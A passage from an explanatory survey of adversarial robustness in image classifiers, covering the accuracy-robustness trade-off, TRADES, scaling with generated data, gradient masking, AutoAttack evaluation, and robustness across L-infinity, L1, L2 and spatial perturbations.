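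Some of their experiments on real images are consistent with this explanation. They trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels very weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored every pixel below a certain correlation. On CIFAR-10, they also trained on equal parts clean and attacked images, with an attack budget of 8/255. Compared with training only on attacked images, this raised clean accuracy from 79.57% to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%. Ordinary training of the same network gave 92.20% clean accuracy, so the mixture recovered less than half of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training.

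### Robust and non-robust features in photographs

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the same two kinds of feature in real photographs. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst allowed perturbation:

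$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Here ρ and γ are the strengths of the correlation before and after the attack, and Δ(x) is the set of allowed perturbations. In the worked example, the attack changes each weak feature's correlation with the label from 0.2 to −0.2, but reduces the strong feature's correlation only from 0.9 to 0.5. A backdoor trigger can also be a robust feature.

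To separate the two kinds of feature, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to build a new CIFAR-10 training set. For each original image, they took a different, randomly chosen training image and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations in the network's last internal layer as the original did. They gave the new image the original's label. Features that the robust network did not use should have been unrelated to the labels, because they came from the random starting image. As a control, they built a second set in the same way using an ordinary network. They then trained new networks on each set without adversarial training and tested them on the standard test images.

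| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images built from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images built from the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the images built from the robust network produced a considerably robust network, although the training included no attacks. This supports the idea that vulnerability depends on which features the data contain. The experiment is weaker evidence about the loss of clean accuracy. The new network was 9.9 points less accurate than the one trained on original images, but the control also lost 7.6 points, so most of the loss seems to come from how the images were constructed.

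A second experiment tested whether non-robust features are useful by themselves. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image by at most 0.5 in L2 so that an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then labeled it with that class. A picture of a dog might look unchanged but carry the label "cat". When they chose the new classes at random, a network trained on these pictures classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly. In a stricter version, they gave every image of a given class the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible contents of the training images would misclassify test images. Accuracy was 43.7%, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

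The small perturbations must therefore contain real information about the classes, and a network that ignores it may lose accuracy. But the experiment does not show that an accurate network needs this information. Ilyas and colleagues describe a problem in which ordinary training finds a non-robust classifier even though a perfectly accurate and robust one exists. If robust features could also identify every image, a network could discard the non-robust ones without losing accuracy.

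Other researchers have questioned how much non-robust features explain. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter test of usefulness, which is whether a network can learn good internal representations from non-robust features alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of these features respond to small details that people also recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of trained weights. Removing such a blind spot need not reduce clean accuracy, because the blind spot contains no information about the label.

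### Are the classes too close together?

If two images with different labels are so similar that the same perturbed image is within the attack budget of both, no classifier can be right about both under attack. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether this happens in four datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones. For every training and test image, they found the closest training image with a different label, measured by L-infinity distance.

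| Dataset | Smallest distance from test to training images | Smallest distance between training images | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

These figures exclude a few duplicates and very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. In every dataset, the distance between classes is more than twice the perturbation budget, so no perturbed image is within the budget of images from two different classes.

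Yang and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists if images of different classes are all at least 2r apart and the attack budget ε is below r. This classifier assigns an input to the class of the closest image. An attack leaves an image within ε of its own class and at least 2r − ε from every other class, so its own class remains the closest. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual budget. They conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. In their view, the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues does not apply to real images, because it assumes overlapping normal distributions and an attack as large as the distance between the class means.

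But the measured distances are not strong enough evidence for this conclusion. Inputs sampled from the problem of Tsipras and colleagues would also look well separated, even though no highly accurate classifier for that problem is robust. The L-infinity distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any single feature, and with 100 noisy features that difference is nearly always large. Among 50,000 inputs from the worked example, the closest pair with different labels would typically be about 2 apart, five times the size of the attack.

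The theorem's classifier also requires every image that could belong to each class, whereas a real classifier is trained on only a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not establish perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution, but they expect close pairs to be too rare to matter on the test sets. Their result rules out one simple form of the first explanation, that the photographs in these datasets are too close together. It does not show whether a network can learn a robust classifier from a limited number of photographs.

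### Learning from too few images

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a problem in which an accurate and robust classifier exists, but learning it takes many more examples than learning one that is only accurate. Inputs from the two classes follow normal distributions with opposite means. When the noise is within a certain limit, a single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. Robustness to an L-infinity attack of size ε requires a number of examples proportional to about ε²√d, where d is the number of features. They prove that no learning algorithm can do much better.

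A case with 10,000 features shows where the extra demand comes from. Each feature has a mean of +1 or −1, depending on the class, and noise with a standard deviation of 4. The learner uses one labelled example as its weights, so each weight is the true ±1 plus a large random error. On a clean input, these errors mostly cancel across the 10,000 features. The score per feature averages 1 in favour of the correct class and varies by only about 0.16, so the classifier is almost always right.

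An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can move each feature against its weight, so the random errors in the weights no longer cancel. The score falls by 0.5 times the average size of a weight. That size is about 3.3, so the score falls to about −0.65 and almost every answer is wrong. If the learner averages ten examples instead, the noise in the weights shrinks and their average size falls to about 1.3. The attacked score is then about +0.35, and almost every answer is right.

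Schmidt and colleagues also explain why robustness is much easier to achieve on MNIST. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, so a classifier can erase a moderate perturbation by rounding each pixel to the closer extreme. In their second data model, where each feature has only two possible values, this rounding removes the need for extra training examples.

The theorem is about robust accuracy and does not by itself explain why clean accuracy falls. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie et al., 2019) addresses that question with a synthetic curve-fitting problem. Ordinary training learns a nearly straight line from a few points, while robust training has to fit a staircase that also accounts for the perturbed points. With little data, the more complicated shape is less accurate between the training points. The difference in clean error shrinks with more examples,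 so in this problem the loss of clean accuracy comes from the shortage of data.

Tsipras and colleagues found a different pattern when they varied the number of real training images. With very few images, adversarial training could improve clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, but it began to reduce clean accuracy as the training set grew. Neither result shows what happens with far more training images than CIFAR-10's 50,000. The earlier pattern suggests that the accuracy loss would eventually shrink, but under the theory of Tsipras and colleagues it could persist.

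Training and test accuracies on CIFAR-10 support the explanation that adversarial training lowers accuracy because there is too little data. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, an adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.84% of clean training images but only 83.51% of clean test images. Under ten-step PGD, it correctly classified about 93% of training images and 43.51% of test images. The network could evidently fit its training images accurately and robustly, but it did much worse on new ones. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly concludes that the difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalise, and that the amount of training data is important.

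Part of the gap in clean accuracy can be closed without more data. Yang and colleagues trained a network on SVHN with the TRADES method and added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Clean accuracy rose from 91.85% to 94.10%, and accuracy under PGD rose from 54.37% to 62.41%. An ordinary network with dropout reached 96.66% clean accuracy, so the gap shrank to about 2.6 points. Since both measures improved together, at least some of the original loss in clean accuracy was not necessary for robustness.

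### What TRADES trades

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed TRADES to let developers choose the balance between the two goals. It rests on a simple division of errors:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

The natural error is the share of images the classifier gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error is the share it gets right without an attack but that an attack can push across a nearby decision boundary. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a natural error of 12.7% and a boundary error of 41.5% under twenty-step PGD.

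The two errors can conflict. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into strips of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the strips makes no natural errors, but an attack of size ε can push every input into a neighbouring strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives every input the same label has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%.

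For two classes with labels +1 and −1, the TRADES objective is

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\phi\big(f(X)\,Y\big)}_{\text{accuracy}} + \underbrace{\max_{X'\in\mathbb{B}(X,\epsilon)} \phi\big(f(X)\,f(X')/\lambda\big)}_{\text{stability}}\Big]$$

The network's score for image X is f(X), and its sign gives the predicted label. The loss φ is small when its argument is large and positive. The first term is the ordinary training loss, which is low when the score has the same sign as the label Y. In the second term, X′ is the image within the budget whose score disagrees most with the clean image's score. Minimising this term pushes decision boundaries away from the training images.

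The stability term penalises any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked images, without using the true label. PGD training as Mądry and colleagues designed it instead penalises a wrong label on the attacked image. A network could reduce the stability term to zero by giving the same output for every image, so the accuracy term is necessary.

A smaller λ gives more weight to stability. In the strips example, a very large λ leads to the classifier with no natural errors, and a very small λ leads to the one that always gives the same label. Later work usually multiplies the stability term by a weight β instead, so a larger β puts more emphasis on robustness. Yang and colleagues tested three values of β, measuring robustness with ten-step PGD.

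| Dataset | Measure | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | 84.96% | 85.55% | 84.46% |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy | 43.66% | 46.63% | 48.58% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Clean accuracy | 92.27% | 90.75% | 88.92% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Robust accuracy | 79.90% | 82.28% | 82.13% |

On CIFAR-10, raising the weight β from 1 to 6 added about 5 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by only half a point. On Restricted ImageNet, raising it from 3 to 6 lowered clean accuracy by nearly 2 points without improving robustness. Raising β therefore does not trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy at a fixed rate. Even at β = 1, the CIFAR-10 network was about 9 points less accurate on clean images than the ordinary network, which reached 93.81%.

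### Unlabelled and generated images

The stability term needs no true labels, so it can also use unlabelled images. In robust self-training, a developer trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, uses it to label a larger unlabelled collection, and then trains a robust classifier on both sets. In the staircase problem of Raghunathan and colleagues, this removed most of the difference in clean error between robust and ordinary training. Their later paper, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), combines the method with TRADES and proves that it avoids the loss of clean accuracy in a form of linear regression. When Yang and colleagues ran a version restricted to labelled CIFAR-10 images, it reached 83.87% to 85.11% clean accuracy, hardly better than standard adversarial training, so the benefit seems to depend on the additional images.

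Researchers now generate most of those images with diffusion models, which produce pictures by removing noise in many small steps. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how much this helps on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. They trained TRADES networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated images. Their best network, trained later on an even larger set, currently leads RobustBench. Its clean accuracy is nearly 8 points higher than that of the most robust entry trained without additional images.

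That network is also very large, so its results alone do not show how much the data contributed. A comparison at equal training computation is more informative. The previous record holder had 267 million parameters and reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack and about 93% clean accuracy. With the same computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters on a larger training set and reached 71.59% under AutoAttack and 93.11% clean accuracy. A network trained only on generated images reached 71.7% and 93.27%.

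These results suggest that a shortage of data causes much of the loss in accuracy. If 93% clean accuracy required non-robust features, a network with over 70% robust accuracy could not have reached it, however much generated data was used in training. The diffusion models that generated the images were trained on CIFAR-10, so the original images must already have contained useful information that adversarial training alone failed to extract.

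### How far can scaling go?

Bartoldson and colleagues used their trained networks to predict what still larger ones would achieve. For perfectly realistic generated images, their formula for the loss is

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while E is the loss that remains however large they become. In the full version, less realistic images raise both B and E, so a large set of them cannot replace a set of realistic ones. With good images, it is most efficient to grow the network and the dataset at about the same rate.

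The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, which is also Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate of human performance. They estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times more than the 10²¹ or so used for their best network. Extrapolating that far is uncertain, and the fitted loss mixes clean and robust performance, so the forecast does not show whether the loss of clean accuracy would disappear. It does suggest that scaling alone will not solve the problem with a practical amount of compute. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) still cites the 90% plateau and likewise emphasises the quality of the generated images.

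### When the attack changes the picture

To find out why robust accuracy might level off, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best network. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. The remaining 727 images, about 7% of the test set, were invalid. Some had become too ambiguous to recognise, and 39% of the invalid images looked so much like another class that most of the human labellers made the same mistake as the network.

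Bartoldson and colleagues put average human accuracy at 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau, assuming that people would correctly label every attacked image the network got right. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human figure to 96.46%. The exact share of invalid images is uncertain because only three people took part, all from the research team. But all three did at least 21% worse on the attacked images than on the unaltered versions, so the attack clearly affected human recognition.

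This finding limits what the distances measured by Yang and colleagues can prove. Photographs of different classes in CIFAR-10 are far apart, but a change of 8/255 can still turn some of them into pictures that people would assign to another class. The benchmark still counts only the original label as correct, so a classifier that labels such a picture as people would is marked wrong. In this limited sense, the first explanation applies to real images, because information that helps a classifier recognise ordinary pictures can lead it to the wrong answer under attack.

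Invalid images could also reduce clean accuracy if they occur during training, because the network would learn to label something that looks like a dog as a "horse". Bartoldson and colleagues found preliminary evidence that training attacks do produce such images, but they did not measure the effect on clean accuracy. They recommend attacks that preserve what an image shows, rather than only limiting the size of the change.

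## Does robustness against PGD carry over to other test-time attacks?

A classifier trained with PGD usually resists stronger attacks of the same norm and budget almost as well as it resists PGD, but it often fails against larger or different kinds of changes. These stronger attacks lower the published robust accuracy of standard adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models by about 2 to 5 percentage points. One CIFAR-10 model had 71% accuracy under the L-infinity attack used in its training, but 16% under an L1 attack and about 9% under small rotations and shifts.

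### How PGD can miss a perturbation

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. An attack may fail because no perturbation within the budget changes the label, or because it didn't find one that does. Both kinds of failure count towards the score, so a PGD score is an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy.

An attack can search poorly because it takes too few steps. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was about 4 percentage points less accurate under twenty steps than under seven. Steps can also be too small. With a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, twenty steps of 0.25 move a pixel by at most 5, so an attack that starts from the original image never reaches the edge of the budget. Steps that are too large can jump over the points where the loss is highest.

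An attack with many steps can still be weak. Croce and Hein (2020) found in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that with most fixed step sizes, the loss stops rising after a few steps, so further steps add little.

Restarts help when a single PGD run gets stuck. The attacker runs PGD from several random points within the perturbation budget, and the image counts as robust only if every run fails. If an adversarial perturbation existed and each run had an independent 20% chance of finding one, a single run would fail 80% of the time, and twenty runs would all fail about 1% of the time. Real runs are not independent, so the gain is usually smaller, and restarts help little if the gradient itself is uninformative.

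### Gradient masking

PGD needs a gradient that shows how to raise the loss. Some defences make this gradient useless without making the model harder to fool, which is called gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. The defences hid the gradient in three ways, and Athalye and colleagues found a way around each.

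- Some defences process the image with an operation that has no useful derivative. Rounding pixels to a few levels, for example, has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. The attacker runs the real operation when computing the output, but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
- Others change the image or the network at random, so that each gradient reflects only one random draw. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws.
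- A third group passes the image through a long chain of computations, in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables, so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the chain.

These attacks reduced the accuracy of six defences to between 0% and 9%, and that of the seventh to 55%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not mask gradients. Its CIFAR-10 network was still 47% accurate at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255).

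Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of masked gradients:

- One-step attacks work better than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks that only query the model work better than attacks that use its gradients.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation still fail on some images.
- Random sampling finds perturbations that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

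A defence can mask gradients without showing these signs. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) make this point about defences that add random noise to a network. They object to treating the list as a sufficient test, though Athalye and colleagues had not claimed that it was.

Gradients can also disappear because a network is very confident. PGD normally maximises the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives the correct label. If z_i is the network's score for class i and p_i its probability, the gradient is

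$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

If the correct class scores 200 more than any other, each wrong class has a probability of at most about 10⁻⁸⁷. That is too small for the 32-bit numbers that networks normally use, so the computer stores it as zero. Every term in the sum is then zero, and PGD never moves. Dividing every score by 100 reduces the lead to 2, which restores a usable gradient without changing any predicted label.

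Croce and Hein tried this on a published CIFAR-10 network whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel. Rescaling the scores was enough to make PGD effective. They also proposed a loss that does not depend on the scale, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For an image that the network classifies correctly, it is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{s_1 - s_2}{s_1 - s_3}$$

Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the network's three highest scores in descending order, and s₁ belongs to the correct class. If the correct class scores 200 and the next two score 0 and −100, the loss is −200/300, or about −0.67. Dividing all three scores by 100 does not change the loss.

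The choice of loss mattered more than the choice of step size. Across 43 models trained for L-infinity robustness, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss. An automatic step size lowered this to 54.00%, and switching to the DLR loss as well lowered it to 48.53%.

### What AutoAttack does

AutoAttack, the test behind the RobustBench figures, combines Croce and Hein's two improved versions of PGD with two attacks of other kinds. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The attacks use the same settings for every model, so a researcher cannot weaken the test by choosing poor settings.

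| Attack | Method | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | PGD with an automatic step size | 100 steps |
| APGD, targeted DLR | The same, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn | 100 steps for each class |
| FAB, targeted | Looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class | 100 steps for each of nine classes |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes and uses no gradients | 5,000 queries |

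APGD starts with steps twice the size of the perturbation budget, so it can first explore the whole allowed region. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41 and 57, and more often after that. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the highest loss has stopped rising, it halves the step size and returns to the image with the highest loss so far.

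Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The developers of that model had tested it using PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts. They reported 52.81%, and AutoAttack gave 52.84% with much less computation. The published figure was more than 10 points too high for 13 models, including eight for which it was more than 30 points too high.

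Standard adversarially trained models lost much less. The models below are for CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 or 0.031.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Published robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 87.11% | 57.4% | 54.92% |
| Rice and colleagues | 85.34% | 58% | 53.42% |
| Zhang and colleagues (TRADES) | 84.92% | 56.43% | 53.08% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | 87.03% | 53.29% | 49.25% |

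Several models that seemed to combine high clean accuracy with strong robustness did far worse under AutoAttack. Six of the CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255 had more than 90% clean accuracy, and AutoAttack lowered their robust accuracy by 15 to 40 points. One had 92.82% clean accuracy and a published robust accuracy of 66.9%, which AutoAttack reduced to 26.93%. Much of the apparent progress in those years in reducing the loss of clean accuracy was therefore a result of testing models with weak attacks.

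The results also show that testing with one attack is not enough to establish robustness. On one of those six models, APGD with the cross-entropy loss left an accuracy of 89.48%, while APGD with the targeted DLR loss left 0%. On another CIFAR-10 model, FAB left the accuracy unchanged at 79.28%, but Square Attack lowered it to 20.44%. Square Attack was also the strongest of the four attacks on all nine MNIST models.

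Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, and attackers can sometimes do better. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object that AutoAttack does not show how far its result is from the true worst case. They compared their own combinations of attacks with AutoAttack on 13 defences for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their combinations did at least as well on 12 defences in the L2 norm and on 10 in the L-infinity norm. An attack adapted to one defence can find still more failures, as happened with MeanSparse.

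### Larger budgets

AutoAttack measures robustness at one budget. Scionis and colleagues instead look for the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each image. If d(x) is the size of the smallest perturbation found for image x, the robust accuracy at any budget ε is the share of images with d(x) > ε:

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}} \mathbb{1}\big[d(x) > \varepsilon\big]$$

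𝒟 is the set of test images, and d(x) = 0 for an image that the model misclassifies without an attack. If the distances for four images are 0.02, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.12, robust accuracy is 75% at a budget of 0.03 and 25% at 0.1. A second model with distances of 0, 0, 0.15 and 0.15 would have 50% robust accuracy at both budgets, which is worse than the first model at 0.03 and better at 0.1.

Such crossings are common among real models. When Scionis and colleagues changed the budget from RobustBench's usual value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two in the L-infinity ranking. A model's leaderboard position is therefore mainly a guide to its robustness against attacks that use the leaderboard's budget.

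*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) shows how quickly robustness can disappear above the training budget. The experiment used Fashion-MNIST (60,000 training and 10,000 test images of clothing, in the same format as MNIST) and a small network with two convolutional layers. Durgule trained one model on clean images only and two on equal parts clean and attacked images, with L-infinity budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, then tested them using twenty-step PGD with three restarts.

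| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Doubling the attack budget from 0.1 to 0.2 reduced the first adversarially trained model's accuracy under attack from 72.98% to 8.35%. Training at 0.2 prevented most of this loss, lowered clean accuracy by only 1.6 points, and slightly improved robustness at 0.1. Clean accuracy may fall more on harder datasets. In the CIFAR-10 models of Engstrom and colleagues, doubling the L2 training budget from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered it by 9 points.

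Durgule mainly studied how each attack progressed from step to step. During attacks at a budget of 0.1, the average loss rose in much the same way for both adversarially trained models, although their accuracy at 0.2 differed by 60 points. Durgule concludes that smooth, similar loss curves are not a measure of robustness. But the two models also had similar robust accuracy at 0.1, so it is not very surprising that their loss curves at that budget were similar.

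The average cosine similarity between successive gradients at the first step, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.758 for the model trained at 0.1 but only 0.198 for the model trained at 0.2. A gradient that keeps changing direction may make PGD less effective, and Durgule did not run AutoAttack, so the 68.24% could be too high. The drop to 8.35% would remain under a stronger attack, which could only lower the figure further.

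### Other norms, rotations and shifts

The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the numbers in an image, so an attacker under an L1 limit can concentrate the perturbation on a few pixels. An L1 budget of 2000/255, or about 7.8, is enough to change seven of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 numbers from 0 to 1. An L-infinity budget of 4/255 rules out such large changes, but it lets an attacker change every number by up to 0.016. Those small changes can total about 48, which is far over the L1 budget.

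Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a separate CIFAR-10 model against each kind of attack and tested each model on both kinds, using 1,000 test images. They used the same wide residual network as Mądry and colleagues. The last column counts only images that the model classifies correctly under both attacks.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | L-infinity 4/255 | L1 2000/255 | Both |
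|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| L-infinity | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| L-infinity and L1 | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

L-infinity training protected only slightly against L1 attacks, whereas L1 training protected considerably against L-infinity attacks. On MNIST, with larger budgets, robustness to L-infinity attacks did not transfer in either direction.

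| Training on MNIST | Clean accuracy | L-infinity 0.3 | L1 10 | L2 2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0% |
| L-infinity | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| L1 | 98.9% | 0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0% |
| L2 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| All three | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

Testing only with PGD would have missed this failure. The model trained on L-infinity attacks appeared to have 78.1% accuracy under L2-limited PGD, higher than that of the model trained on L2 attacks. An attack that uses only the model's decisions reduced its accuracy to 14.0%. The difference comes from gradient masking, although nobody had designed the network to hide its gradients.

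Tramèr and Boneh traced the masking to the network's first layer, which had learned to filter out any pixel value below 0.3. Background pixels in MNIST are black, with a value of 0, so an L-infinity attack of size 0.3 cannot push them past the threshold. An L2 attack of size 2 can raise some background pixels to 0.5 or more, but the layer's output is flat at 0, so the gradient does not show which pixels to raise. The thresholds therefore make the model robust to L-infinity attacks, while its robustness to L2 and L1 attacks is only apparent.

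Rotations and shifts are another kind of perturbation, and researchers also use them in adversarial training against backdoors. Tramèr and Boneh allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. Their CIFAR-10 model trained on L-infinity attacks classified about 9% of images correctly under the worst such change, compared with 5.9% for the ordinary model. A model trained on rotations and shifts classified about 83% correctly under these changes but 0% under L-infinity attacks.

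More recent models also do worse outside the L-infinity norm. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench in several norms. Average robust accuracy across the norms was 12.3 points lower than in the L-infinity norm alone, and the worst case was 23.5 points lower. L1 attacks consistently did the most damage to the L-infinity models the paper examined norm by norm.

### Why some perturbations conflict

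A model trained on one kind of attack might fail against another just because it wasn't trained on that one. In some problems, though, no training could make a model robust to both. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for the two-class problem of Tsipras and colleagues, in which one strong feature usually equals the label and many weak features are only slightly correlated with it.

A feature that is robust under one norm can be non-robust under another. In the earlier worked example with 100 weak features, a classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps 95% accuracy under an L-infinity attack of size 0.4. An L1 attack of size 2 can change that feature from +1 to −1, which reduces accuracy to 0%. For a classifier that averages the weak features, the L-infinity attack reduces accuracy to 2.3%, but the L1 attack can shift the average by only 2/100 = 0.02, which leaves accuracy at about 96%.

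No way of combining the features avoids this conflict. The proof uses one L-infinity attack that reverses all the weak features and one L1 attack that reverses the strong feature. After the L-infinity attack, an input with label +1 has the strong feature of a typical +1 and the weak features of a typical −1. An input with label −1 has the same distribution after the L1 attack. The classifier cannot distinguish the two, so any label it assigns is right for one and wrong for the other.

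Let a be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on such inputs, and b the probability that it answers +1 on the reverse combination. Since the two labels are equally common, its accuracies under the attacks are

$$A_\infty = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(a + 1 - b\big) \qquad\qquad A_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(b + 1 - a\big)$$

The two accuracies add up to 1, so their average is 50%, no better than giving every input the same label. Since these are only two of the allowed attacks, the worst-case average can be lower. Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs mutually exclusive perturbations.

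They prove a similar result for rotations and shifts in a slightly different version of the problem, where the features form a grid. A spatial attack can move the strong feature to any of N positions and hide it among the weak ones. A classifier could ignore those positions, but it would then depend on weak features that an L-infinity attack can reverse. As N grows, the best possible average accuracy approaches 50%. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction already give 49 positions.

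Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their distributions are much simpler than real data. The conflict on CIFAR-10 is much milder than in the theorem. The model trained on L1 attacks averaged about 60% over the two norms, and the model trained on both averaged 64.1%. The theorem explains how a conflict can arise, but experiments are needed to measure how large it is for photographs.

### Training against several kinds of perturbation

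A developer who expects several kinds of attack can train on all of them. Tramèr and Boneh tried two versions of this, both of which attack each training image in every allowed way. The "max" version trains only on the attacked copy with the highest loss, while the "average" version trains on all the copies. The last row of each table above gives the results of the max version, which did slightly better when the test required robustness to all the norms at once.

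On CIFAR-10, the combined model classified 61.1% of images correctly under both the L-infinity and the L1 attack. This is about 5 points below the 66.2% expected if a single model matched the best specialised model in each norm and the two attacks succeeded on the same images as far as possible. Its clean accuracy, 91.2%, was between those of the two specialised models. It also reached 100% accuracy on its training images, so it had learned to resist both attacks there but did so less well on new images, much like the models trained on too little data.

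The gap was larger on MNIST, where the best possible result was 71.8% and the combined model reached only 52.4%. Part of the gap arose because the model had again learned the threshold trick. It was trained on PGD-style attacks, and masking their gradients could lower the training loss without making the model robust to L1 and L2 perturbations. Adversarial training with strong gradient attacks can thus itself cause gradient masking.

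Training on several attacks also takes more computation. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh used ten attack steps for the L-infinity norm and twenty for L1, so each image needed 30 steps instead of ten. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) reduces the computation by training on one kind of perturbation at a time, on the assumption that training must cover every kind, but not all at once. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) similarly draws one norm for each batch of images.

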